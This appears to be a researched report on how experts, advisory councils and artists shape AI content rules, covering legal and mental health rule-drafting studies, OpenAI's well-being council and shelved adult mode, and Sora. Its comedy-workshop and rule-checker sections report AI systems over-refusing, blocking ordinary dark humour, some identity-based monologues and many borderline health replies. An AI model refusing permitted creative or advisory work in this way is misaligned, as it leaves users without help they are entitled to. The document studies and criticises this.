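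The trial did not test drafting without experts, so its only evidence of what professionals contribute comes from comparing its rules with the published documents. That comparison is uneven because the Model Spec has to cover every subject, whereas each group concentrated on a single field. A careful layperson who spent 25 minutes on legal chatbots would probably also write something the Model Spec lacks. OpenAI also keeps detailed taxonomies confidential, so a rule that looks new to the public may be familiar inside the company.

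A fairer test would give professionals and a company's own policy staff the same tool, scenarios and time. Judges who did not know which group wrote which rules would then compare the rules and the replies each set produced.

### What the experts' rules contained

The experts were most specific about when a chatbot should refer someone to a human. One mental health group let the model offer empathy and reassurance, but wanted it to defer to a therapist when the conversation turned to particular treatments, such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A law group wanted the model to direct users to a lawyer if they wanted to share confidential information, because the information may be legally privileged, meaning a court cannot normally force its disclosure.

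Several groups also wanted the model to ask questions before it helped. One law group required it to know the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. Another told it to withhold help if it could not learn essential facts such as the date and place of an alleged offence and the person's current legal status. For mental health, one group listed questions about how long the problem had lasted, how distressing it was, and what the person had already tried.

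These questions would make many answers more accurate, but they could also put people off. Someone whose brother was arrested an hour ago may need to know right away that he can ask for a lawyer, and having to provide a list of facts first would serve them badly.

Three groups told the model to disclose early in the conversation that confidentiality was limited or absent. One of them, drawing on its members' own practice, also told the model to then ask whether the user had any questions about those limits. A therapist's version of this disclosure would need some rewriting for a chatbot. Therapists explain when they must break confidentiality, such as when there is an immediate risk of harm. A chatbot's user also needs to know that the company may hold the transcript and that a court can order the company to hand it over.

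Other rules dealt with technique. Two mental health groups wanted the model to use motivational interviewing, in which a therapist helps people find their own reasons to change, but to avoid it when the risk was high. A third group wanted the model to give crisis contacts "without much additional text". This rule is useful because chatbots tend to give long, sympathetic answers, which a general instruction to be caring could easily encourage.

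Some of the lawyers' new rules closely resemble ideas from the earlier legal workshops, even though those workshops were part of the comparison set. Participants in those workshops had already said that a chatbot should warn users that conversations are not privileged, and that the right answer depends on where the user lives. Rules in this trial often seem to have counted as new because someone had turned a known concern into a step the model could carry out. This may still be the most valuable thing a professional can give a company that knows about the concern but has no procedure for it.

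### Starting from cases

Cheong and colleagues held their seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, 12 of them practising attorneys. OpenAI paid for the project through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants. Several of the researchers later worked on PolicyPad.

The workshops drew on case-based reasoning, which has a long history in law and moral philosophy. People decide particular cases first and then work out which facts made the difference. A lawyer asked whether chatbots should give legal advice may simply say no, but if the same lawyer is shown a message from a tenant whose landlord has changed the locks, they have to decide what the chatbot should tell the tenant and why.

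The researchers collected 33 such cases, covering housing, employment, family and criminal law, from a legal advice forum on Reddit and from legal practice. Participants in each workshop received 20 cases and seven possible types of reply, from a content warning to a recommendation of specific actions. They spent 10 to 15 minutes choosing replies for two to four cases and noting what had influenced their choices. They then discussed those choices for about half an hour, and as they built on one another's points they noticed issues they had missed on their own.

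From the notes and transcripts, the researchers drew 25 considerations in four groups.

| Group | Examples | How it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Age, location, legal knowledge, money, honesty, intent | Special laws may protect a minor |
| The question | Missing facts, area of law, what is at stake, type of answer wanted | A criminal charge makes a human lawyer essential |
| The AI system | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias | The user cannot sue for malpractice as they could sue a lawyer |
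| Effects | Harm to the user, harm to other people | Advice to someone accused of harassment could hurt the victim again |

A general principle such as "be helpful and avoid harm" would not lead a developer to most of these considerations. But the list does not include a way to weigh them. For example, if a user facing a criminal charge can't afford a lawyer, the lack of money is a reason to give a fuller answer, but the risk of prison is a reason to leave the matter to a lawyer. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how each consideration should change the reply, so the workshops mostly produced good material for writing rules.

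### "What can I do?" and "What should I do?"

One law group in the PolicyPad trial wrote a short rule for this problem, under which the model should answer "what can I do" questions and defer "what should I ..." questions to a lawyer.

Suppose an employee writes that their employer has not paid last month's wages. If they ask what they can do, the model can explain how to complain to a labour agency or file a small claim, what deadlines apply, and which records to keep. Under the rule, the model leaves the question of what they should do to a lawyer, because answering it would mean weighing the strength of their evidence against the danger of losing the job.

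The rule follows an existing legal boundary. US states prohibit people without a licence from giving others legal advice, but providing legal information has generally not led to punishment. Participants in the 2023 workshops made much the same distinction, which Cheong and colleagues explain using a standard method of legal analysis in which a lawyer identifies the issue, states the relevant rule, applies it to the facts, and reaches a conclusion. The first two steps count as information and the last two as opinion.

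On this view, a model may tell a user that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but it should not tell a user who drank and then fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car whether they broke that law. Participants also counted predictions about winning a case and comparisons of costs and benefits as opinion.

The wording of a question is a poor guide to whether answering it counts as legal advice. Cheong and colleagues reproduce some examples from Texas guidelines on what court staff may answer. Staff may help a person who asks what they can do if they cannot afford the filing fee, but they may not answer a woman who asks whether she can be made responsible for debts that her former husband agreed to pay in their divorce settlement. Both are "can" questions, but answering the second requires applying the law to a particular settlement. Judges have had trouble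 with the boundary too. In a 1966 Connecticut case, the court decided that publishing a booklet on trusts and tax amounted to giving unauthorised legal opinions.

The group's rule would therefore work better if it barred the model from applying the law to the user's own facts. That version conflicts with the other groups' demand that the model collect those facts first. Many participants in 2023 liked the idea of a chatbot that asked follow-up questions, much as a law firm does at an intake meeting. One attorney objected that narrowing down the facts and applying the rules would begin to "make the AI become your lawyer".

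A model could use the facts only to find the relevant law and suggest the right kind of lawyer. This would respect the line, but people who cannot afford a lawyer would benefit least.

### Where the experts disagreed

Feng and colleagues write that the lawyers in the 2023 workshops all agreed that AI should not recommend actions. In the PolicyPad trial, some lawyers thought it irresponsible for a model to draw any conclusion about what legal steps to take. Others had no objection, since lawyers' professional rules do not bind AI systems.

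Together, the two studies suggest that legal opinion had become more permissive, but the earlier one shows less agreement than Feng and colleagues report. Cheong and colleagues say that recommending actions received "few votes", whereas a content warning received none. Most of their 20 participants plainly preferred information to recommendations, but the individual scores in the appendix imply that at least three accepted recommended actions in at least one case. Two of the three, an attorney and a law student, did so in both of the cases they judged.

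Familiarity with AI may also explain part of the difference. Among 20 participants in 2023, those who used AI more in daily life were open to more tailored replies, though the small sample makes this result tentative. Eleven of the twelve law participants in the PolicyPad trial used AI tools regularly.

The mental health groups disagreed about whether a chatbot should ever act like a therapist. Some members accepted this as a stopgap for people on long waiting lists. They also differed on whether the model should keep its replies generic until it had properly assessed the user or vary its empathy with how much distress the user expressed. The lawyers broadly agreed that a model should not act like a lawyer and considered empathetic replies undesirable in legal conversations. A company that wrote one rule on warmth for all subjects would therefore have to overrule one profession or the other.

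Experts can also disagree about a requirement as simple as a disclaimer. Every group in the PolicyPad trial considered disclaimers when it assessed the model's replies. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies and agreed least about how well the replies explained the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, because they gave high scores only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that this colleague gave a 4.

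A precise rule can help the two psychiatrists grade such replies the same way without settling which of them is right. If the rule requires an explicit reminder, both can check whether the reply includes one, and their scores will probably converge, though one of them may still think the rule is bad.

This may help explain why clinicians agree much more in some studies than in others. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a 2026 validation study of a public safety test called VERA-MH, clinicians rated conversations on specific points, such as whether the chatbot had confirmed that the user was having suicidal thoughts. Their reliability was about 0.77. The psychiatrists' scores were far lower, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. High agreement on a detailed test also does not prove that experts would have chosen the same test.

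Group drafting can hide this kind of disagreement, and may have done so in the 2024 workshops. Feng and colleagues noticed that participants in the trial tended to agree with their group and rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness.

### What changes when experts can test a rule

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from a university. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 weeks one researcher spent with a team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers first wrote their own criteria for judging the chatbot's answers, using best-practice guides they found online. They thought these criteria were too generic, so they paid teaching experts to revise them in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each.

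The experts made the criteria more descriptive and clarified the questions that an AI grader would use. They also compared the grader's scores with their own and found disagreements, but made only minor edits afterward. They could not change a criterion and immediately see the new score, which one expert asked to be able to do. Several found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot.

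One developer guessed that expert help could raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but the study contains no measurement to support this. The experts later found it too tedious to rate full conversations with the criteria, so the developers took over, confident that they now understood how an expert would judge. This left the team with criteria that experts had edited, but without experts checking how people applied them.

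The format of AI rules does not seem to be a serious obstacle for professionals. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes three legal experts who wrote a new rule for a risk that one of them thought was missing. They easily understood the structured template, although they copied it into Word to edit it. Predicting how a model will behave under the rule is much harder.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) show in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* how far a rule's effect can depart from its purpose. Other members of the research team drafted four rules for mental health chatbots from published guidelines, and two trainee clinical psychologists on the team then corrected and finalised them. One rule requires a crisis contact whenever the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. Another forbids the chatbot from giving a dose for any medication it names.

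A language model answers questions about each conversation, such as whether the person is in acute distress, and a conventional program applies the rules to the answers. When the clinicians' ratings revealed an ambiguity about self-injury without suicidal intent, one clinician resolved it in writing and the team added the decision to the rules.

The team then tested a revised version on 500 borderline health prompts. The system blocked 80 replies (16%), up from 30 (6%). The new rules accounted for only six of the extra 50. Most of the rest came from changes to the questions that the team put to the language model. One change was meant to narrow the definition of acute distress, but in 56 conversations the model could no longer determine whether the definition applied. The system treated uncertain cases as crises and blocked the replies.

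A group testing five scenarios by eye, as in the PolicyPad trial, could easily miss an effect like this. After measuring it, the team asked the clinicians whether the system should keep being cautious when in doubt. Both knew the drawback and said it should. Lyu and colleagues still consider the system unready for the public because only 56 of the 500 replies passed through unchanged.

An AI grader also applied the written rules, judging each conversation in a single step. It marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis contact as needing one. Even when clinicians agree on a rule's wording, the software that applies it can produce very different results.

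### Effects on users and on newer models

None of these studies followed the people the rules are meant to help. In the PolicyPad trial, experts tested the chatbot on sample conversations and then rated one another's rules. A rule that sends users to a therapist at the right moment is useful only if they can afford one, get an appointment and go.

Detailed rules may also help regardless of who writes them. *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025) compared small models trained on specific mental health principles with models trained on vaguer ones. The specific principles raised the average score for adherence to practice guidelines by 47% over a model with no principles, and the vague principles raised it by 25%. Small models with specific principles also outscored a larger model. Researchers, not clinicians, wrote the principles. If much of the benefit comes from detail, a company's policy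 staff could get some of that detail from textbooks, and professionals would matter most where practice differs from textbooks or textbooks don't cover the situation.

How much detailed rules help may depend on the model. Feng and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, because it had few built-in behavioural rules, and they supplied the experts' rules as instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic train their specifications into their models, and both now rely more on the model's judgement. A model with good judgement might ask a distressed person how long they have felt that way without being told to. A fixed list of questions could make its responses worse, for instance by leading it to ask someone to rate their distress just after they have described it at length.

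The procedures may also be worth keeping, because even a model with good judgement needs to be told that users' chats lack legal privilege, or that a therapist would stop motivational interviewing when the risk is high. A profession can supply that knowledge along with the reasons. Researchers could test the two approaches by giving one copy of a model the full procedures and another only the reasons behind them, then comparing their replies in situations the drafters had not foreseen.

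## Can an advisory council stop a product?

In January 2026 all eight members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI reportedly objected to a planned feature for erotic conversations. Two months later the company shelved it. The council had no power to block the feature, and nothing public shows that its objection was the main reason. Pressure from investors and staff, technical problems and a change of business plan were also reasons to shelve it.

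### The council's mandate

In September 2025, OpenAI said it had been convening experts in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction since earlier that year. It said they would help define and measure well-being, help design safeguards, and advise on product decisions, research and policy, and that OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices.

OpenAI introduced the eight members of its council on 14 October. Their fields included children's use of social media, child development, and digital treatments for depression and anxiety. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It didn't say how long members would serve or how they would reach a joint view, and it didn't commit OpenAI to publishing the council's advice or replying to it.

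OpenAI had already consulted individual members while developing parental controls. It asked them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages.

ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reported criticism that the council had no suicide prevention specialist. This was a serious gap, because OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old user. The company could still get advice on crisis intervention from its Global Physician Network.

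### From announcement to shelving

OpenAI had been considering erotica long before it set up the council. In a draft Model Spec published in May 2024, it said it was exploring whether to allow explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that people should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed. Jang ruled out sexual deepfakes.

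On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December. The council had held its first formal session the week before. OpenAI's account of that session doesn't mention erotica.

Accounts of what happened next inside the company come mostly from unnamed sources. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, published by The Decoder, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Altman's post surprised OpenAI's staff. The Journal also reported that OpenAI briefed the council on the feature in January 2026, and that members warned it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According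 to The Decoder, the company had already told the council that it would go ahead.

The Decoder writes that the members "voted" against the feature. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on the same report, says only that their warning was unanimous. A formal vote would suggest that the council had a procedure for taking positions, but eight people could voice the same worry at a briefing without one. Without published minutes, outsiders can't tell which happened.

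OpenAI told the Journal that the feature would produce text, which a spokesperson described as smut and not pornography, and that its age-prediction system met industry standards. In early March, the company said it was delaying the launch to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. It still intended to release the feature.

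By 26 March, OpenAI had put the feature "on hold" with no timeline, a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times (Business Today, 2026). The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. When asked for more, it had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). OpenAI did not say what part, if any, the council had played.

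In September, ChatGPT's adult content option still had no launch date, but OpenAI had not cancelled it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT would discuss sex education and relationships but could still refuse explicit requests.

The council continued after the dispute, with fewer members. In February, OpenAI credited it with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who is notified if the adult may need support. In April, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI*, the notes of a meeting with European online safety groups, described the council as guiding the company's ongoing work. By June, OpenAI's web page listed six members and no longer included Sara Johansen, a Stanford psychiatrist, or Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist.

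OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quotes a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. Her name and field suggest she is the former council member, though the announcement doesn't say so. A council member who joins the staff may well gain influence, but is no longer an outside critic.

### Did the council's objection decide it?

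The best evidence for the council's influence is OpenAI's stated reason, that it needed to study emotional attachment, which is close to what the council had warned about. But the Journal reported that OpenAI's employees had raised similar concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the displacement of real relationships. OpenAI could therefore have decided to study attachment without the council.

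The timing also counts against the simple story that the council stopped the feature. Altman had promised it for December, so the January briefing can't explain why OpenAI missed that date. The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout* points to a "code red" memo in which Altman told staff to concentrate on the core ChatGPT experience through the first quarter of 2026. In early March, after the briefing, OpenAI was still saying the feature would launch.

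Several other causes are plausible, and more than one may have been at work.

| Possible cause | Public evidence | What would strengthen the case |
|---|---|---|
| The council | All eight members reportedly objected; OpenAI later cited a similar concern | An internal decision document that gives the council's advice as a reason |
| Staff | Reported pushback; a former senior employee said the issue contributed to their departure | Records showing that managers changed the plan after staff objected |
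| Investors | Two people told the Financial Times that some investors saw little upside for the risk | Dated objections from investors shortly before the decision |
| Age estimation | The system reportedly took minors for adults about 12% of the time | OpenAI revives the feature once errors fall or identity checks are in place |
| Training problems | Models trained on sexual material reportedly also produced illegal scenarios | Test results showing that the feature failed a launch standard |
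| Business priorities | The December memo, the early March statement, and the closure of the video app Sora in the same week | Cuts at the same time to products that had raised no safety concerns |

News reports of the Financial Times story mostly attribute the decision to shelve ChatGPT's adult mode to staff and investors. Sriram's Reuters report mentions both groups and the company's wish to focus on core products, but not the council. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers but suggests the investors' objection may have decided the outcome. OpenAI has not confirmed this interpretation.

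There is also good evidence that OpenAI dropped the feature because its business plan changed. The company was preparing for a possible stock market listing and wanted to combine ChatGPT and its coding tools in one "super app". CSET's *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) summarises an Axios analysis that treats the decision as part of a wider move from experimental consumer features to business tools. If that explanation is right, OpenAI might have dropped the feature even if the council had approved of it.

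The council may also have had an indirect effect, through a leak. The Journal's report appeared in March, between OpenAI's promise to launch later and its decision to stop. The members' private warning, which included a memorable phrase, became a public embarrassment while the company was courting investors. Nobody has published evidence that this changed anyone's mind, but it fits the dates better than the January briefing alone.

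On the present evidence, the council was one of several sources of opposition and probably not the decisive one. If OpenAI had already made up its mind about the launch before the January briefing, asking for the council's views on it was close to tokenism. OpenAI had listened to members about the wording of messages to parents, where following their advice required little sacrifice.

### The 12% error

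The most concrete obstacle was age estimation. OpenAI's system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as language, activity and the content they ask for. According to Engadget's summary of the Journal's report, the system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

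Accounts of the Financial Times story give an error rate of about 10% or more. The Next Web takes this to mean that one in ten users could be misclassified, which is a different measure. The share of minors a system misses does not measure how many adults it mistakes for minors, and a company can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other.

Suppose a stricter setting missed 3% of minors but mistook 10% of adults for minors. With 100 million minors and 800 million adults, 3 million minors would still get adult treatment, and 80 million adults would have to prove their age to get it. OpenAI says it gives people the teenage settings when it is unsure and lets them appeal, so it has chosen to put more of the burden on adults. The 12% figure suggests that this approach still missed too many minors.

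How much this mattered depends on whether every user would have had to show an identity document, which the reports leave unclear. Altman had promised erotica for verified adults, and Business Today says the feature would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18. The Next Web says OpenAI relied on age prediction instead of identity checks. If every user had to show a document, a wrong prediction would not by itself have let a minor in, but if the prediction alone unlocked the feature, the 12% error rate was a very good reason not to launch.

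Even when OpenAI correctly identifies a user as a minor, that user may still see material the company says it blocks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported in October that Common Sense Media had found that safeguards in the teenage version of ChatGPT did not work as promised.

### The case for the feature

Altman argued that most adults did not need the precautions. In a post quoted by 404 Media, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. When critics objected to the plan for erotica, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reports that he compared the policy to how society treats R-rated films, protecting children while giving adults latitude. OpenAI would still refuse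 content that harmed others and would respond differently to users in crisis.

This is a reasonable position. Adults can lawfully read and write erotica, and when ChatGPT refuses to edit a romance novelist's scenes, the novelist is worse off and no one is safer. Refusal may not prevent the use that worries clinicians either, because smaller, less scrutinised companies already sell AI-generated adult content, as The Next Web notes.

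The comparison with films is weakest on the council's main concern, because a film doesn't reply to viewers, remember their bad week or continue a relationship with them. But those differences are reasons to worry about attachment, and people become attached to chatbots without any erotica. 404 Media quotes a user who was distressed after OpenAI replaced its models in August 2025. The user said they had nobody else to talk to, and they missed a chatbot that "genuinely talked" to them.

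OpenAI could have let ChatGPT help with explicit fiction while barring it from playing the user's sexual partner. That would have given the novelist most of what they wanted and weakened the council's worry about dependence, though the worry about minors would have remained. It is unclear from public accounts of the January briefing whether anyone proposed this.

A specialist in sexuality might have helped, but none of the six council members' profiles on OpenAI's page mentions sex therapy, sexual medicine or research on sexuality, and the two former members are known for other work. OpenAI says the clinicians who advise it on model behaviour work in psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention. It may have consulted sexuality specialists privately, but it names none in its public statements about the feature.

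The council was well qualified to warn about dependence and risks to children. It was less qualified to judge what adults might gain from erotic conversation, or to tell ordinary use from compulsive use, as sex therapists must with their clients. A unanimous vote by people with similar expertise is weaker evidence than one by a more varied group.

### Google's and Twitter's councils

Two earlier councils were even less secure than OpenAI's. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council on the ethics of advanced technology. It was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week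 after announcing it, before it had met.

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. The council grew to about 100 independent organisations and experts, who advised on subjects including harassment, child safety and suicide but had no authority over decisions. In December 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dissolved the council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting. Three members had resigned a few days earlier, saying that users' safety was getting worse.

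Neither company needed the members' consent to end the arrangement. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. OpenAI also has a body with more authority than its expert council, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, says this committee "provides governance" over safety practices across OpenAI. The company said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release. With a right to refer unresolved objections to that committee, the well-being council's members could have appealed after OpenAI told them it would proceed.

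### Making advice visible

A veto would be hard to justify. OpenAI picked the members of its council, and like Altman, they were not elected. Letting eight people block hundreds of millions of adults from lawful material would raise its own problem of legitimacy. More modest changes would at least let outsiders see what influence the council had.

**Publishing the advice** would have helped most. A short statement in January 2026 could have recorded whether the members voted, whether they opposed all erotica or only this version, and what would change their minds. However, companies share less with advisers who may reveal their plans, and some experts speak less freely in public. OpenAI could reduce these problems by releasing the advice after a fixed delay or once it has made its decision.

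**A duty to reply** would require the company to answer each recommendation in writing. OpenAI might have said that it accepted the concern about minors and would not launch until the system missed fewer than, say, 1% of them, but that it rejected the concern about dependence. Outsiders could then have compared the March decision with those reasons. Instead, they have to infer the council's influence from how closely a leaked warning resembles a one-sentence statement to a newspaper.

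Fixed terms would make it harder for a company to drop members who give unwelcome advice, and easier to notice if it did. When OpenAI's list shrank from eight names to six, readers could not tell whether the missing members had resigned, finished their service or taken another role. But Google's council had a fixed term and a promise of publication, and Google abolished it anyway. A written commitment to explain any early closure would make closing a council more awkward, though it would not prevent it.

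Members' ties to the company also need disclosure. OpenAI had already appointed one council member, Robert Ross, to advise its commission on the company's non-profit work. Readers should be able to take this into account, though it isn't evidence of bias and someone who knows the company may advise it better. The council's announcement doesn't say whether members are paid or must wait before taking a job at OpenAI.

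OpenAI has since adopted rules of this kind for four outside organisations that examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out protocols for dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The company could adapt most of these protocols for the council without giving it any power over launches.

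## What have artists and performers obtained, and by what means?

Artists and performers have tried to influence AI content rules by giving feedback when a company asked for it, by protesting in public, and by bargaining, backed by laws, contracts and unions. Bargaining has worked best, although performers mostly used it to make a company enforce a rule it already had. The clearest change to a rule came in October 2025, when OpenAI said it would give film studios and other copyright holders more control over their characters in its video generator, Sora. Copyright law probably influenced that decision more than consultation did.

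### Twenty comedians and a chatbot

In August 2023, researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind began asking professional comedians how well chatbots worked as writing partners. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson et al., 2024) describes four workshops with 20 comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and ten online. All already used AI in their work, and each received £300 for a three-hour session.

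The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with a chatbot, trying to produce material they would be comfortable performing. Those in Edinburgh used GPT-3.5, and those online chose between versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They then filled in questionnaires and spent an hour in a focus group. The chatbots averaged 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Many comedians found the chatbots useful for structure or a rough first draft, but wrote the jokes themselves.

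Safety filters blocked much ordinary comic material, including sexual jokes, dark humour and deliberately offensive lines. One comedian said the chatbot stopped helping with dark material because it seemed to treat it as a sign that the writer was suicidal. Clinicians want chatbots to detect indirect signs of suicide risk, but this comedian's experience shows that doing so can also stop them from helping with legitimate creative work.

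The filters also treated some groups differently. A chatbot declined to write a comic monologue about Asian women, citing its commitment to a respectful and inclusive environment. Another participant then asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one. Other comedians found that the chatbot removed gay language from their material, or that they had to replace terms such as "white supremacy". The filters seemed to react to the mention of a group or a charged term, regardless of who was speaking or who the joke targeted. Comedians care a great deal about that difference, which they describe as "punching up" at the powerful or "punching down" at the weak.

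Several participants wanted performers to control the filters themselves. They argued that writers already moderate their own work, because discarding cruel or lazy jokes is part of writing good ones. Mirowski and colleagues proposed that communities of artists agree on their own norms and adapt models to them. They also suggested giving a model more context, such as who will perform the material and for what audience.

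The researchers raised a good objection to their own proposal. Unlike a comedian, an AI model can't use a reclaimed slur as a member of the group it once insulted, and it can't face the audience afterwards. A company would also struggle to tell whether someone asking for a racist joke is a comedian who wants to subvert it or a person who just wants the joke.

The workshops are better evidence of how filters fail comedians than of how often this happens. The researchers expected complaints about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and blandness, and they asked the groups about these subjects. The participants were also unusually open to AI, and two of the researchers perform comedy with it.

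When participants asked whose side the researchers were on, the researchers said they wanted the industry to listen to criticism and change. But they report no change to a content rule at Google or OpenAI, and they leave their proposals for others to take up. In Arnstein's terms, this was consultation, with no assurance that the people who write the rules would act on what participants said.

Current models are far more capable than the ones the comedians used, but a model can get better at writing jokes and still refuse requests for them just as often. The study found little sign of progress. Scores rose from 50 in August 2023 to 60 that December, but the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher could easily retest the refusals by asking a current model for the same monologue about 20 different groups, many times each, and counting how often it refused.

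A later exercise with OpenAI's video generator produced a similar complaint about blandness. In *Here's What Happened When We Prompted Sora With Taglines From Oscar-Winning Documentaries*, anlen and Cizek describe showing the resulting clips to seven people who work in documentary film. The panel noticed that the clips included few women and little conflict, even when a tagline described war or class struggle. Nobody on the panel could tell whether filters or training data were responsible.

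### The Sora testers

OpenAI's test programme for Sora involved many more artists than the comedy workshops did. After announcing the tool in February 2024, the company gave about 300 people from more than 60 countries free early access and collected their feedback. They included visual artists, designers and filmmakers.

On 26 November 2024, some of the testers gave the public access to Sora, which OpenAI had not yet released, and published an open letter. In the letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company valued at $150 billion. They considered the competition, which would screen films by a few of the artists, poor compensation for the publicity OpenAI gained. They also said that OpenAI had to approve every video before a tester could share it. They called the programme "art washing", meaning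 that OpenAI was using artists to persuade the public that Sora was good for art.

The protesters did not oppose AI as an artistic tool, and many had adopted it early in their own work. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* reports that the letter had 16 authors, so most of the testers did not put their names to it, although some signed anonymously.

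OpenAI closed access for all the artists after three hours. By then, users had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024). The protesters gave up their own access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) pointed out that they had opened up the tool but not the model's code. OpenAI could therefore shut the leak down quickly.

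An OpenAI spokesperson replied that taking part was voluntary, that testers had no obligation to give feedback, and that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora and helped the company decide which features and safeguards to prioritize. This doesn't contradict the main complaint, because artists can influence a product while the company uses their names to sell it. The spokesperson's published statement also didn't address the most serious restriction, which was that testers needed approval to show what Sora produced and so couldn't freely show the public where it fails.

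At least one rule changed because of the testers. In its *Sora System Card* (2024), published with the public release on 9 December, OpenAI wrote that artists had helped it understand how a visible watermark limited their work. It therefore let paying users download videos without one, but kept hidden metadata recording where a video came from. OpenAI also said it had learned that artists would need more flexibility on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allows. The comedians had asked for something similar, but OpenAI did not name the subjects, so outsiders cannot check what changed.

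OpenAI did not connect either decision with the protest. It said it had drawn on nine months of observations and more than 500,000 requests, and it released Sora only 13 days after the letter appeared, so ordinary feedback is the more likely cause. The protesters had asked for fair pay, more openness and support beyond publicity. According to anlen and Cizek, a series of promotional screenings of artists' films for industry executives followed in New York, Los Angeles and Tokyo.

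Ordinary feedback did not get the testers everything they wanted either. They valued being able to animate an uploaded photo or video of a real person, but OpenAI considered this too open to abuse to offer everyone. The Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that only a small set of invited testers could make videos of people this way at launch.

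To protect living artists from imitation, OpenAI also set up Sora to rewrite user requests for videos in their style. OpenAI described this as a cautious approach while it learned how creative people used the tool, and noted that some creators might have concerns about imitation.

The watermark concession did not carry over to the next model. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, every video had a visible watermark, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). A watermark spoils a filmmaker's shot, but it lets viewers know that an actor never said the words they are hearing. Artists who use a video generator and performers who appear in its output may therefore want opposite rules.

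### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

Sora 2 could produce realistic people with synchronised speech, and OpenAI released it with an app for sharing the results. OpenAI's written rules for living people were strict from the first day. Under the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), dated 30 September, the system would not generate public figures from a text request. It would also block videos of any real person except users who had agreed through "cameo", a feature that let people lend the app their likeness and control its use. This is an opt-in rule, which requires a person's agreement first, whereas an opt-out rule lets the company go ahead until the person objects.

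Accounts differ on what OpenAI told Hollywood before the launch. In *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*, Lee and Masunaga cite two unnamed people who said that actors would appear in Sora 2 unless they opted out. OpenAI denied this and said it had always intended to give actors control.

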